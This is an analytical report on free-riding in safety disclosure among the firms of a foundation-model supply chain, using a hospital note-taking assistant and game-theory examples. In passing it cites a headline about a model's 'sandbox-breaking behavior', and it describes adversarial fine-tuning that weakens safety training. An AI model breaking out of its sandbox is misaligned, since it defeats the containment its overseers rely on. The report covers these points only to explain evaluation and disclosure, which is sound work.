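# Free-riding and verifiable safety disclosure in foundation-model supply chains

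## The firms in the chain and the safety documents they can publish

A foundation model is a large AI model that other firms can adapt to many uses. Its supply chain is the set of firms that bring it from training to the customer. Typically, one firm trains the model, another adapts it to a particular job, and a third runs it on its servers and sells access. Customers want to know whether the finished product is safe, and any of these firms can help by publishing what it knows about the risks, tests and safeguards. Publishing costs money, but the trust it earns benefits every firm with a stake in the sale. A firm free-rides when it publishes nothing because it can benefit from the trust a partner's disclosure earns without paying for its own.

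### A note-taking assistant and the firms behind it

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such chains with an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, a second fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples), and two hospitals supply the examples. This section uses a similar app, a clinical note-taking assistant for hospitals, as its example.

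The developer trains a general language model and publishes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. A model released this way is called "open-weight", and anyone who downloads the weights can run, copy or alter it. The fine-tuner, a small health-software company, trains the downloaded model on transcripts of visits paired with the notes doctors wrote. It also builds the software around the model, including the screen on which a doctor corrects and signs each draft note. The host runs the tuned model, lists it in a catalogue and bills the customers. The buyer is a hospital, which sees none of this work but has to judge whether the draft notes will leave out details such as a penicillin allergy.

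Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, describes nearly the same roles but calls them model providers, model adapters and hosting services. It adds application developers, who build the software around a model. In the example, the fine-tuner does that job too. Real chains are often more complicated, with one firm in several roles and steps that repeat or run in parallel. European law uses its own terms, "provider" and "deployer".

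Suppliers pass models down the chain either as weights or as access through an API, an interface that lets a customer send text and get an answer without ever holding the model. Customers pay fees to the suppliers above them. The form of supply also affects what a developer can learn later. A developer that runs the model itself can watch how customers use it. OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025, and it explains on its help pages that it receives no data from copies that others run on their own machines, unless they choose to share it.

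Open-weight models usually come with documents and terms of use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a large public platform for sharing models, as of January 2026. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, and 85.0% had an explicit licence. Fields specifically about safety appeared for 75.2% of the models, but only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, a list of what users may not do with the model. A fine-tuner therefore almost always receives some documentation, but much of it lacks detail. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without naming a test or a way the model fails.

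The fine-tuner cannot easily fill the gaps by inspecting what it has received. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup rather than a stack of Lego bricks, because the firms' contributions are hard to separate once one firm has trained on top of another's model. A firm usually knows its direct suppliers but may know little about those suppliers' own suppliers. If the assistant omits an allergy from a note, the cause could be the developer's training, the fine-tuner's training, or an interaction between them.

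### Model cards, system cards and evaluation reports

Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the model card in 2019 as a standard description of a single model. They intended it to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) lists the usual headings, which cover who built the model and when, its version and licence, how to run it, its intended users, the uses it is and isn't meant for, and how well it performs. On Hugging Face, the sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional.

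A system card covers the model and what surrounds it: filters, standing instructions, monitoring and the product itself. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the reasoning that risk arises where data, model and product meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why this wider scope is useful. The two products have identical weights, so a description of the weights alone could not tell them apart. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards that block dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users.

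By contrast, OpenAI calls the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published for its open-weight models, "a model card, rather than a system card", because other firms will build the systems and decide how to keep them safe. OpenAI adds that some of these firms will need extra safeguards to match the protection in its own products. The card reports scores on a test of health conversations but says the models are "not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease". That is reasonable for a developer, but if the note-taking assistant runs on such a model, the card covers little of what the hospital needs to know. Only the fine-tuner, perhaps with the host's help, could write a system card for the assistant.

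An evaluation report is narrower, giving the method and results of particular tests, and its writers may have no part in making or selling the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside bodies tested that model before its release, including the UK government's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit evaluator. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR worked with an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report state how much access, time, money and computing power the evaluators had, what incentives they worked under, and what they assumed.

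### Making a model safer, testing it, publishing the result

The word "safety" in a document's title can obscure the difference between making a model safer, testing it, and publishing information about it. OpenAI did all three with gpt-oss. It made the models safer by filtering hazardous biological material out of the training data and teaching them to refuse harmful requests. It tested them by fine-tuning the larger model for harm, as an attacker might, and measuring how dangerous the result was. It published information about the models in a model card.

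Any of these can happen without the others. The fine-tuner might train its assistant to flag drug names it is unsure of but never measure whether the flags work. The host might test every model in its catalogue but not publish the results. A firm can also publish a long, honest account of an unsafe product, so the transparency scores that outside groups give developers don't measure safety.

Testing at one stage also does not carry over to the next. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a supply-chain risk in which organisations adopt fine-tuned models from public platforms without repeating the original safety training, and it sets out to measure the damage on 14 versions of two small open-weight models. Because some of these versions were made unsafe on purpose, the paper can show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety, but not how often an ordinary clinical fine-tune does so.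 That possibility is enough to prevent the developer's test results from settling whether the assistant is safe.

### What disclosure costs

Testing is the easiest part to price. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once each through nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. That is roughly $4,400 a model. Single runs overstate reliability. On one benchmark, success can fall from 60% to 25% when it is measured as consistency over eight runs. Running the whole exercise eight times would cost about $320,000. Harder tests cost more to begin with. *AutoformBench* (2026) reports a cost of $125,606 for nine models on a single benchmark of advanced mathematics, or about $14,000 each.

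These tests measure ability, and they leave out the check a hospital would most want, which is having clinicians compare draft notes with recordings of the visits. The costs are trivial for a large developer but not for a small fine-tuner. Hugging Face observes that a lab able to fine-tune a modest model can no longer assume it can afford the benchmarks the field takes seriously. Some of the spending is also wasted, because developers, academics, auditors and journalists each pay to run much the same tests.

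Testing also takes time, and a firm that delays a launch to test its model loses sales in the meantime. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for testing most of the gravest risks. The survey also reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

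Someone then has to write the document. Anthropic's September 2026 card runs to 212 pages, compared with a page or two for cards in 2019. Only 125 of those pages concern safety in the ordinary sense, meaning dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the model's conduct. Most of the rest cover the model's welfare and its general abilities. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, puts the June card for Claude Fable 5 at 319 pages. Page counts are only a rough guide to effort, and AI can now produce a first draft, but the draft still needs checking. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* examined 48 machine-written cards and found invented material in the entry on intended users in 15 of them, an error that would be serious for a medical product.

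Some developers have to do much of this writing anyway. The European code requires the most advanced laboratories to submit a report covering their test methods, risk assessments and incident procedures (Christoph, 2026, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*). They can edit that report for publication, whereas a small fine-tuner would probably have to write one from scratch.

Disclosure has two further disadvantages, neither of which has a listed price. The first is legal and commercial exposure. Anthropic acknowledges in its card that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A competitor's sales team or a plaintiff's lawyer can quote a sentence like that. The fine-tuner's equivalent would be the share of notes in which the assistant missed an allergy. The second is the loss of secrets. Anthropic describes its training data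 only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic material. A small company whose main advantage is its collection of visit transcripts has at least as much reason to be vague.

If a firm decides whether to publish before it has done any testing, the expense of testing counts against publication, along with the writing, the exposure and the loss of secrets. Once the firm has the results, it has already spent the testing money, so only the other three still count against publication.

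### Payoffs, equilibrium and what "verifiable" means

Economists would treat the firms' decisions as a game, a situation in which each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. A firm's payoff is its gains minus its costs once every firm has chosen. Its revenue share is the part of the product's revenue that it keeps. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm could do better by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good, even for the firms.

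Suppose a credible safety document from any one of the firms would bring the assistant $200,000 in extra hospital contracts, and a second document would add nothing. The fine-tuner keeps 50% of revenue, the host 30% and the developer 20%. All these figures are invented.

| Firm | Gain if another firm discloses | Payoff if it discloses alone, at a cost of $120,000 | Payoff if it discloses alone, at a cost of $80,000 |
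|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | $100,000 | −$20,000 | $20,000 |
| Host | $60,000 | −$60,000 | −$20,000 |
| Developer | $40,000 | −$80,000 | −$40,000 |
| All three together | – | $80,000 | $120,000 |

If disclosure costs $120,000, the only equilibrium is for no firm to disclose. Any firm that did would lose money, although the three together would have a net gain of $80,000. If disclosure costs $80,000, the fine-tuner discloses and nets $20,000, while the host and the developer gain a combined $100,000 without disclosing anything.

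In general, if the document raises revenue by G and costs c, a firm with revenue share s will pay for it alone only when s × G is greater than c. The chain as a whole gains whenever G is greater than c. If the cost is between s × G and G, here $100,000 to $200,000, no firm pays for a document that would profit them all. Open weights can make this worse. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss, requires no fee, so the developer's share of the assistant's revenue may be zero. The developer would then need another reason to disclose, such as its reputation.

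The arithmetic assumes that a safety document from any firm in the chain is enough, and that hospitals believe what they read. Both assumptions are questionable in real chains. For example, a developer's model card may reveal little about the tuned model.

Economists call a disclosure "verifiable" if a firm can withhold it but cannot falsify it, either because others can check it or because the punishment for lying is heavy. An exam certificate works this way, since a job applicant may leave a poor grade off a CV but cannot turn it into a good one. A disclosure can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it or the result comes from a badly chosen test.

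Many safety documents fall short even of this. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* notes that a model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty, and Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card in-house. OpenAI's health scores for gpt-oss are closer to the economists' ideal, since anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can rerun the test. A hospital could not rerun it on the note-taking assistant if the fine-tuner kept the tuned weights private.

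*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) found that the division of responsibility for safety between the developers and users of open models is unclear and lacks established norms. The Partnership on AI workshop gave model providers the leading role in safety testing, with support from adapters and application developers, but this division concerns who is able to test and doesn't settle who should cover the cost. In the example, the developer probably has the most money and the most experienced testers, yet it may earn nothing from the hospital's contract. The fine-tuner knows the product best but can least afford the work. All of these firms gain from disclosure, and it remains unclear which of them should pay for it.

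## Finding out who holds safety information and who publishes it

It is easier to decide which firm should pay for a disclosure after identifying the firms that could write it. An inventory can identify them, with a line for each kind of safety information a buyer might need. Each line names the firms able to produce the information, what it would cost each of them compared with the others, and who already publishes it. The table does this for the note-taking assistant. Its costs are judgements rather than measured prices, and the last column describes what firms in these positions usually publish.

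| Information | Who can produce it | Relative cost | Who publishes it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer for the base model, fine-tuner for the visit transcripts | Low for the firm that collected the data; other firms cannot reconstruct it | Some developers, mostly in outline; few fine-tuners |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Developer; in principle, anyone with the weights | High for everyone, but lowest for the developer, which has specialist staff | A minority of developers |
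| Tests after fine-tuning | Fine-tuner; host for standard tests only | Moderate for the fine-tuner; high for the host, which has no clinicians; impossible for the developer without the tuned weights | Some fine-tuners, often without enough detail to interpret the result |
| Safeguards at the host | Host | Low for the host; other firms can only probe from outside | Little systematic evidence |
| Incidents in use | Fine-tuner and hospital for faulty notes, host for outages and blocked requests | Low for the fine-tuner if its software records corrections; impossible for the developer without reports from the others | Few firms, and mainly security incidents |

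A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone do serious harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The hospital has little direct use for the result, but a single test by the developer can cover every product built on its model. If a hundred fine-tuners repeated the test, each would need its own specialists. The fine-tuner is better placed to measure missed allergies, because it has the tuned model, the transcripts and the doctors' notes, and the developer has none of them.

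The fine-tuner can also count incidents easily, because its own software could compare each draft with the version the doctor signed and flag every drug or allergy the doctor had to add. The fine-tuner would need the hospital's permission to use patient records. The count would be too low, since busy doctors miss some omissions, but it would still be better than anything the developer could produce.

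### What developers publish

Most evidence on who publishes what concerns developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data or the results of its risk tests. Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

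That fall overstates how much less developers are publishing. Only nine of the 100 indicators were the same in both years. Another 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the rest harder to satisfy. The companies also changed. The four new to the Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5. In 2024, every company wrote its own report. Reports compiled by the researchers tend to score about half as much, partly because a company can disclose information that no outsider could find.

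Some of the decline is real, though. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower in 2025. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, ranging from a gain of 31 points for IBM to a loss of 37 for Mistral. Those eight fell by about six points on average, a third of the headline figure. A few companies also stopped publishing facts they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power.

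The results on individual topics are more useful for an inventory than the average. Companies earned 15% of the available points on the properties of their training data, 31% on how they acquired it, and 32% on risks. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk tests.

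Most of the missing information probably exists. IBM earned every point on the resources that went into its model, such as data, computing power and labour. Midjourney and Mistral earned none, although they also train models for sale. Anthropic described the information for 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary, which implies that it has the information. Google acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 30 indicators, for reasons that included trade secrets and security.

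Small developers have shown that describing training data is feasible. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five such summaries and gave four a passing grade, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and for Apertus, a Swiss model. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. A summary also contains much less information than a fine-tuner would need to trace a fault to its source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

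Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of their 500 models for safety terms based on a list from NIST, the US standards agency. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many terms a model's documentation contained, so a fine-tuner can't assume that a popular base model has better safety documentation. The developer was a much better predictor. Model cards from Meta and Google contained many of the terms, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. The most common topics were information security, which came up for 288 models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which came up for 256.

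Counting keywords is a crude method, since a card can mention biological weapons without reporting a test. Developers also reuse their own templates, which alone would make their cards similar. Even so, the finding is useful to fine-tuners. They should read a developer's documentation before choosing its base model, because a high download count doesn't mean the documentation is good.

Chae and colleagues also describe a problem of "hidden heritage". Developers often train models on text or feedback generated by other models, and rarely record this in any standard way. The developer in the example may therefore have its own suppliers, and the fine-tuner cannot see how they influenced the model.

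Documentation may get thinner still when another firm modifies a model. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rated 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU AI Act's documentation requirements. OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored 31 out of 42. Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, which Nous Research built on a Mistral model, scored lowest, at 18. That is only one model, and vendors themselves provide better evidence on firms further down the chain.

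### What vendors can learn about the models they build on

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, interviewed nine people from AI vendors and ten from public agencies about the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that US state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. They also scored 39 completed forms. Many vendors build on other companies' models, and these vendors described an "inability—not unwillingness" to answer some questions, such as those about the original training data. Several participants suggested that the form offer standard answers for the most common base models, since so many vendors use the same ones.

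Nine interviews are too few to show how common the problem is, and a vendor has an obvious motive to present reluctance as inability. The completed forms help to tell the two apart. Of the 39 forms, 22 contained little or no relevant information on training data, which secrecy upstream could partly explain. But 21 contained no performance results for the vendor's own product, and 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. A vendor can test its own product without knowing its supplier's secrets if it has examples, a way of scoring them, and time.

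Some vendors gave other reasons for saying little. One said it would not want to describe its methods because they gave it an advantage over competitors. Another pointed out that anything it told a government agency could reach a competitor through a public-records request.

By the same reasoning, the maker of the note-taking assistant has a good excuse for omitting the base model's training data, but a much weaker one for omitting how often its product misses an allergy. The maker may also have no legal right to the training data. Chae and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires developers to give technical documentation to firms building on their models, but generally exempts models under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk.

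### What firms know once the product is in use

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models after release. It finds that the leading organisations have made significant progress in sharing information about usage. They have made moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations, while the other organisations have made limited progress. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the public does not know how common other kinds of misuse are or how often serious incidents occur.

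How much a firm can know about the use of its model depends on its place in the supply chain. Partnership on AI finds that companies hosting their own services can track, without compromising privacy, how and why people use a model. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't, and Chae and colleagues add that it often has no practical way to detect misuse. Developers that sell to businesses can also lack usage information. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the Transparency Index, disclosed that they lacked key information from the firms deploying their models about how much customers used the models and for what.

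In the example, the host can see how many notes the assistant writes, when the service fails and which requests its filters block. Transcripts and notes both pass through its servers, so it could in principle compare them to look for omissions, but its contracts and the rules on health records would probably prevent it from reading either.

None of these studies scores hosts on their own safeguards. The Index comes closest, with developers earning 75% of the points for protections further down the chain, which include measures they recommend to firms building on their models. But readers cannot tell from a recommendation whether the host has switched a filter on. The host knows this, and publishing it would mostly mean describing its own settings.

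Someone outside the chain who finds a fault may have nowhere to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, checked whether 264 AI vendors had policies for accepting reports of security flaws. They found that 36% had no policy and only 18% mentioned AI risks. The vendors that specified which AI problems they would accept reports about were typically model providers. Vendors of generative-AI applications, such as the fine-tuner, typically did not mention AI problems. The most common exclusions were jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) and hallucination (a model making things up). A hospital that found an invented dose in a note might therefore have to complain through its customer contract, where no other hospital would see the complaint.

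Public databases fill some of the gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The rise partly reflects wider use of AI. The database also relies on people to notice and submit incidents. If a doctor adds a missing allergy before signing and doesn't report the error, the database won't include it.

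### Why the developer's card does not cover the assistant

Even if the developer published everything it knew, the hospital could not judge the assistant from that, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training and, less obviously, its fairness. In a case study, Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned base models that had been trained to meet a fairness condition, such as making predictions that are statistically unrelated to a person's sex, and found that fine-tuning could undo the condition. The base model's design still affected how well the tuned model could combine accuracy with the fine-tuner's own standard of fairness. A card that truthfully described the base model as fair would mislead a buyer who assumed that the tuned model was fair too.

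Testing each part separately can also miss faults that arise when the parts interact. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this accumulation of effects a cascade. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an AI service from another supplier classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even if no single component failed.

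The note-taking assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the host masks patients' names before a transcript reaches the model, and its filter mistakes an unusual drug name for a surname. The model then writes a fluent note that leaves the drug out. The filter may have passed the host's tests on names, and the model may have passed the fine-tuner's tests on unmasked transcripts. Both examples are invented, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how often cascades occur, but their explanation of why firms overlook them is persuasive. Each firm can usually see only the components it manages, and open weights contain no information about the software that other firms have put around the model.

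Testing the whole assistant as the hospital will use it could catch the missing drug. Neumann and Singh point out that such a test reveals the outcome but not how it came about, so the firms would still need to examine the parts. Here the test would require both the fine-tuner, which has the transcripts, and the host, which controls the filter. The inventory should list this test separately, because otherwise each firm can assume that the other has done it. Someone would also have to check that the host serves the model the firms tested.

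Information can lose accuracy as firms pass it along. Hopkins and colleagues studied this using explanations of individual decisions, and their example was a hiring tool built from several companies' models. An explanation here is an estimate of how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Each firm can examine only its own model, so it combines its own estimate with those from its suppliers. Every estimate contains some error because a firm can do only a limited number of trial runs.

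For a chain of d firms in a row, they proved an upper limit on the expected error (measured as a squared distance) in the last firm's explanation:

error ≤ C^(d−1) × e + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

Here e is the error in the first firm's explanation, K is the error that each later firm adds, and C is the factor by which each firm can magnify the error it receives. If C is 2, and e and K are both 1, the limit is 3 for two firms, 7 for three and 15 for four. If C is below 1, inherited errors shrink at each step, so errors don't have to grow rapidly.

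They then simulated chains of small neural networks on artificial data, with 50 runs and 100 cases in each. As the chains grew longer and each firm had more suppliers, the combined explanation became less like one computed with access to every model. A rejected job applicant who followed a combined explanation would also have had to change more about their application to get a different decision.

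These explanations are not safety reports, and in the simulations each model passed its output to the next, which is different from fine-tuning. The result applies to the assistant mainly because the errors came from firms having no access to one another's models. Open weights remove part of that problem, because a fine-tuner willing to do the work can test the base model instead of relying on the developer's account. The hospital can't test the base model and has to rely on the fine-tuner's summary of what the developer wrote.

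### Telling inability from silence

A firm that cannot disclose is not free-riding, and fining it would produce no information. The inventory should therefore record whether each firm already holds the safety information, could produce it with its existing resources, or would have to get it from someone else.

The fine-tuner can measure how often the assistant misses an allergy, but it cannot describe the base model's training data. The host can describe its filters. The base model's developer cannot count the assistant's errors, though it could if it supplied the model through its own API.

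A firm can easily claim that it cannot disclose something, so the claim needs some support. The scoring rules that Wan and colleagues used offer a simple way to provide it. A developer earns the point for an indicator if it discloses that it lacks the information and names the party it depends on for it. The fine-tuner could likewise state that it does not know what went into the base model and name the developer, so that the hospital would know whom to ask. Similar firms' disclosures also help test the claim. Since IBM has named the main sources of its training data, another developer cannot plausibly call the task impossible, though it may find it more costly.

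Sometimes a firm cannot disclose safety information because of its own choices. A host that deletes its logs every night cannot count last month's incidents, and a fine-tuner may have signed a contract that forbids it to share the developer's test results. The Index generally awards the point when a contract prohibits disclosure, as long as the company is clear about the obligation. That is reasonable for scoring present conduct but too lenient for assigning duties. The host could start keeping logs, and the firms could permit disclosure in their next contract, so the inventory should list such information as obtainable and note what would have to change.

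Cost can blur the distinction too. The fine-tuner has the weights, so it could in principle repeat the developer's dangerous-capability tests, but it would have to hire biologists and security specialists. A small company that sells note-taking software is effectively unable to do that. It could, however, check a few hundred draft notes against recordings of the visits, though this might take more of clinicians' time than it would like to pay for. If it hasn't done this check, or hasn't shared the results, the likely reason is what it expects to gain or lose by publishing.

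## Testing whether the firms are free-riding

A fine-tuner that could count missed allergies but publishes nothing may be waiting for its partners to pay for the evidence. It may also lack the data, fear a lawsuit or want to protect a secret. A small game with invented numbers is enough to work out what a free-rider would do, which is a useful first step in telling free-riding from these other reasons.

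### One disclosure between two firms

This example starts with the developer and the fine-tuner and leaves out the host. Suppose the fine-tuner has given the developer the tuned model and a set of test transcripts, so either firm could run the same evaluation of the note-taking assistant. Suppose also that the developer earns a licence fee from every hospital contract. If either firm publishes the evaluation, their joint revenue rises by 10 (in units of $10,000), of which the developer keeps 4 and the fine-tuner keeps 6. A second evaluation adds no revenue. Disclosing costs 3, including the test itself, and the firm that discloses pays all of it. Both firms decide at the same time whether to disclose.

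In each cell below, the developer's payoff comes first.

| | Fine-tuner discloses | Fine-tuner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | 1, 3 | 1, 6 |
| Developer stays silent | 4, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the fine-tuner expects the developer to stay silent, it discloses, because disclosing earns it 3 and silence earns it 0. If it expects the developer to disclose, it stays silent, because silence earns it 6 and disclosing earns it only 3. The developer reasons the same way, earning 1 rather than 0 by disclosing when the fine-tuner is silent, and 4 rather than 1 by staying silent when the fine-tuner discloses. The game therefore has two equilibria in which exactly one firm discloses. Joint profit is 7 in both, but each firm earns 3 more when the other is the one that discloses. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, because one firm's disclosure makes the other's less likely.

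The payoffs alone don't determine which firm discloses, so both may stay silent. A third equilibrium describes this stand-off, with each firm disclosing with a certain probability, which can also represent its partner's uncertainty about what it will do. A firm will randomize only if disclosing and staying silent have the same expected payoff. The fine-tuner gets 3 by disclosing, and by staying silent it expects 6 times the probability that the developer discloses, so the developer must disclose with probability 1/2. The developer gets 1 by disclosing, and by staying silent it expects 4 times the probability that the fine-tuner discloses, so the fine-tuner must disclose with probability 1/4. The probability that neither discloses is therefore 1/2 × 3/4, or 3/8.

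In this equilibrium, the developer earns 1 on average and the fine-tuner earns 3, no more than each could have guaranteed itself by disclosing. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, found the same result in the general version of the game, where several people want a job done and one volunteer is enough to do it.

If the cost of disclosure rises to 5, the developer would lose money by disclosing, regardless of what the fine-tuner did. The fine-tuner would gain 1 by disclosing, so it discloses, and the developer gains 4. If the cost rises to 7, neither firm discloses, although a disclosure would bring in 10 between them and leave them jointly 3 better off.

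A hospital can't tell the firms' silence at a cost of 7 from a stand-off at a cost of 3. In the stand-off, each firm is waiting for the other to publish. At 7, each would stay silent even if it knew that its partner would never publish, because its own share of the revenue doesn't cover the cost. At that cost, neither firm is strictly free-riding, since there is no disclosure to ride on. To end the silence at 3, the firms only have to settle which of them pays, whereas at 7 they have to split the cost.

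This game is a constructed illustration, because no published model of an AI supply chain appears to make disclosure the firms' choice. The nearest, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), has one model provider and several competing customers, but those firms choose how much to spend on making the model safer. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer chooses its price and how open to make its model. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* does treat disclosure as a choice, but the firms are two rival laboratories deciding whether to share warnings with each other. Outside AI, *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that one party's disclosure can discourage another's because of what the audience infers from silence. That mechanism is separate from free-riding, and the game here leaves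 it out.

### Which firm is likely to give way

In the third equilibrium, the fine-tuner discloses half as often as the developer, even though it has more to gain from disclosure. This is because each firm's probability of disclosing has to leave the other firm indifferent between disclosing and not. The developer gains so little from disclosing that it would consider doing so only if the fine-tuner were unlikely to.

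Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, doubted that people behave like this. He imagined three bystanders, only one of whom can swim, watching someone drown. In equilibrium, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. He tested this prediction on 328 students at the University of Mannheim, who each made one choice for money in one of ten versions of the game, and he analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood the payoffs. In the two-player versions, each player received 100 points if anyone volunteered. Volunteering cost one player more than the other in all but one of these versions.

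The table gives the share of students who refused to volunteer. Diekmann didn't match the students with partners, so the last column multiplies the two refusal rates to estimate how often a random pair would have had no volunteer.

| Costs of volunteering | Low-cost player refuses: predicted, observed | High-cost player refuses: predicted, observed | Nobody volunteers: predicted, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
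| 40 and 50 | 50%, 33% | 40%, 55% | 20%, 18% |
| 20 and 80 | 80%, 16% | 20%, 93% | 16%, 15% |
| 10 and 50 | 50%, 5% | 10%, 81% | 5%, 4% |

The equilibrium is wrong about which player is more likely to volunteer. Students with a low cost usually volunteered, and students facing a low-cost partner usually left it to that partner. Yet the predicted chance that nobody volunteers is close to the estimate in all three rows. This may be a coincidence, because when both players had a cost of 50, the prediction was 25% and the students' choices imply about 15%.

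In theory only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, and in the disclosure game it is 3/4 for the developer and 1/2 for the fine-tuner. If firms behave like the students, the fine-tuner will usually disclose and the developer will usually free-ride. Firms have lawyers, meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, so the students are only a rough guide. But their behaviour suggests looking first at the firm that gains less from disclosure.

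Timing can have the same effect. A developer normally releases its model, with or without an evaluation, before the fine-tuner has a product to sell. If the developer says it will publish nothing further and the fine-tuner believes it, the fine-tuner does best by disclosing, which earns it 3 instead of 0. The developer then earns 4 instead of 1. But the fine-tuner may doubt the developer, which could still test the assistant later. The fine-tuner could also pressure the developer by refusing to launch until the developer had published, if it were able to wait.

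### Adding the host

The host also gains when hospitals trust the assistant, so each of the other two firms can wait for one more partner to disclose. To keep the algebra simple, suppose all the firms are alike. Each gains v if any firm discloses and pays c if it discloses, with c smaller than v. Let q be the probability that any one firm does not disclose, and n the number of firms.

A firm that discloses gets v − c for certain. A firm that stays silent gets v unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1). In the equilibrium where every firm is undecided, the two options are worth the same:

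v − c = v × (1 − q^(n−1))

It follows that q^(n−1) = c/v, and so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). The probability that all n firms stay silent is q^n, or

(c/v)^(n/(n−1))

With v = 4 and c = 2, two firms each stay silent 50% of the time, and the chance that neither discloses is 25%. With three firms, each stays silent 71% of the time, and the chance that none discloses rises to 35%. That chance approaches 50% as the number of firms grows.

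This calculation is favorable to the host because it assumes that the host's gain of 4 is added to what the others earn. If the host instead takes its share from the same total of 8, each firm's gain falls to about 2.67, and the chance that nobody discloses rises from 0.25 to 0.65. Most of that increase comes from splitting the revenue into smaller shares rather than from adding a partner.

The theory predicts that in larger groups each person volunteers less and the group ends up without a volunteer more often. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm the first prediction but typically fail to find the second. Diekmann's students fit this pattern. When everyone's cost was 50, the share who refused rose from 39% in pairs to 72% in groups of five. If their choices were independent, the chance of having no volunteer rose only from about 15% to 19%, whereas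 the theory predicts a rise from 25% to 42%. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* also shows that when effort succeeds only some of the time, adding people can raise or lower the chance that somebody succeeds. This applies to safety tests, since an evaluation may fail to convince a hospital.

So the increase from 0.25 to 0.35 is weak evidence that a chain with a host will disclose less overall. There is better support for expecting each firm in the chain to feel less responsible.

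### When buyers need both evaluations

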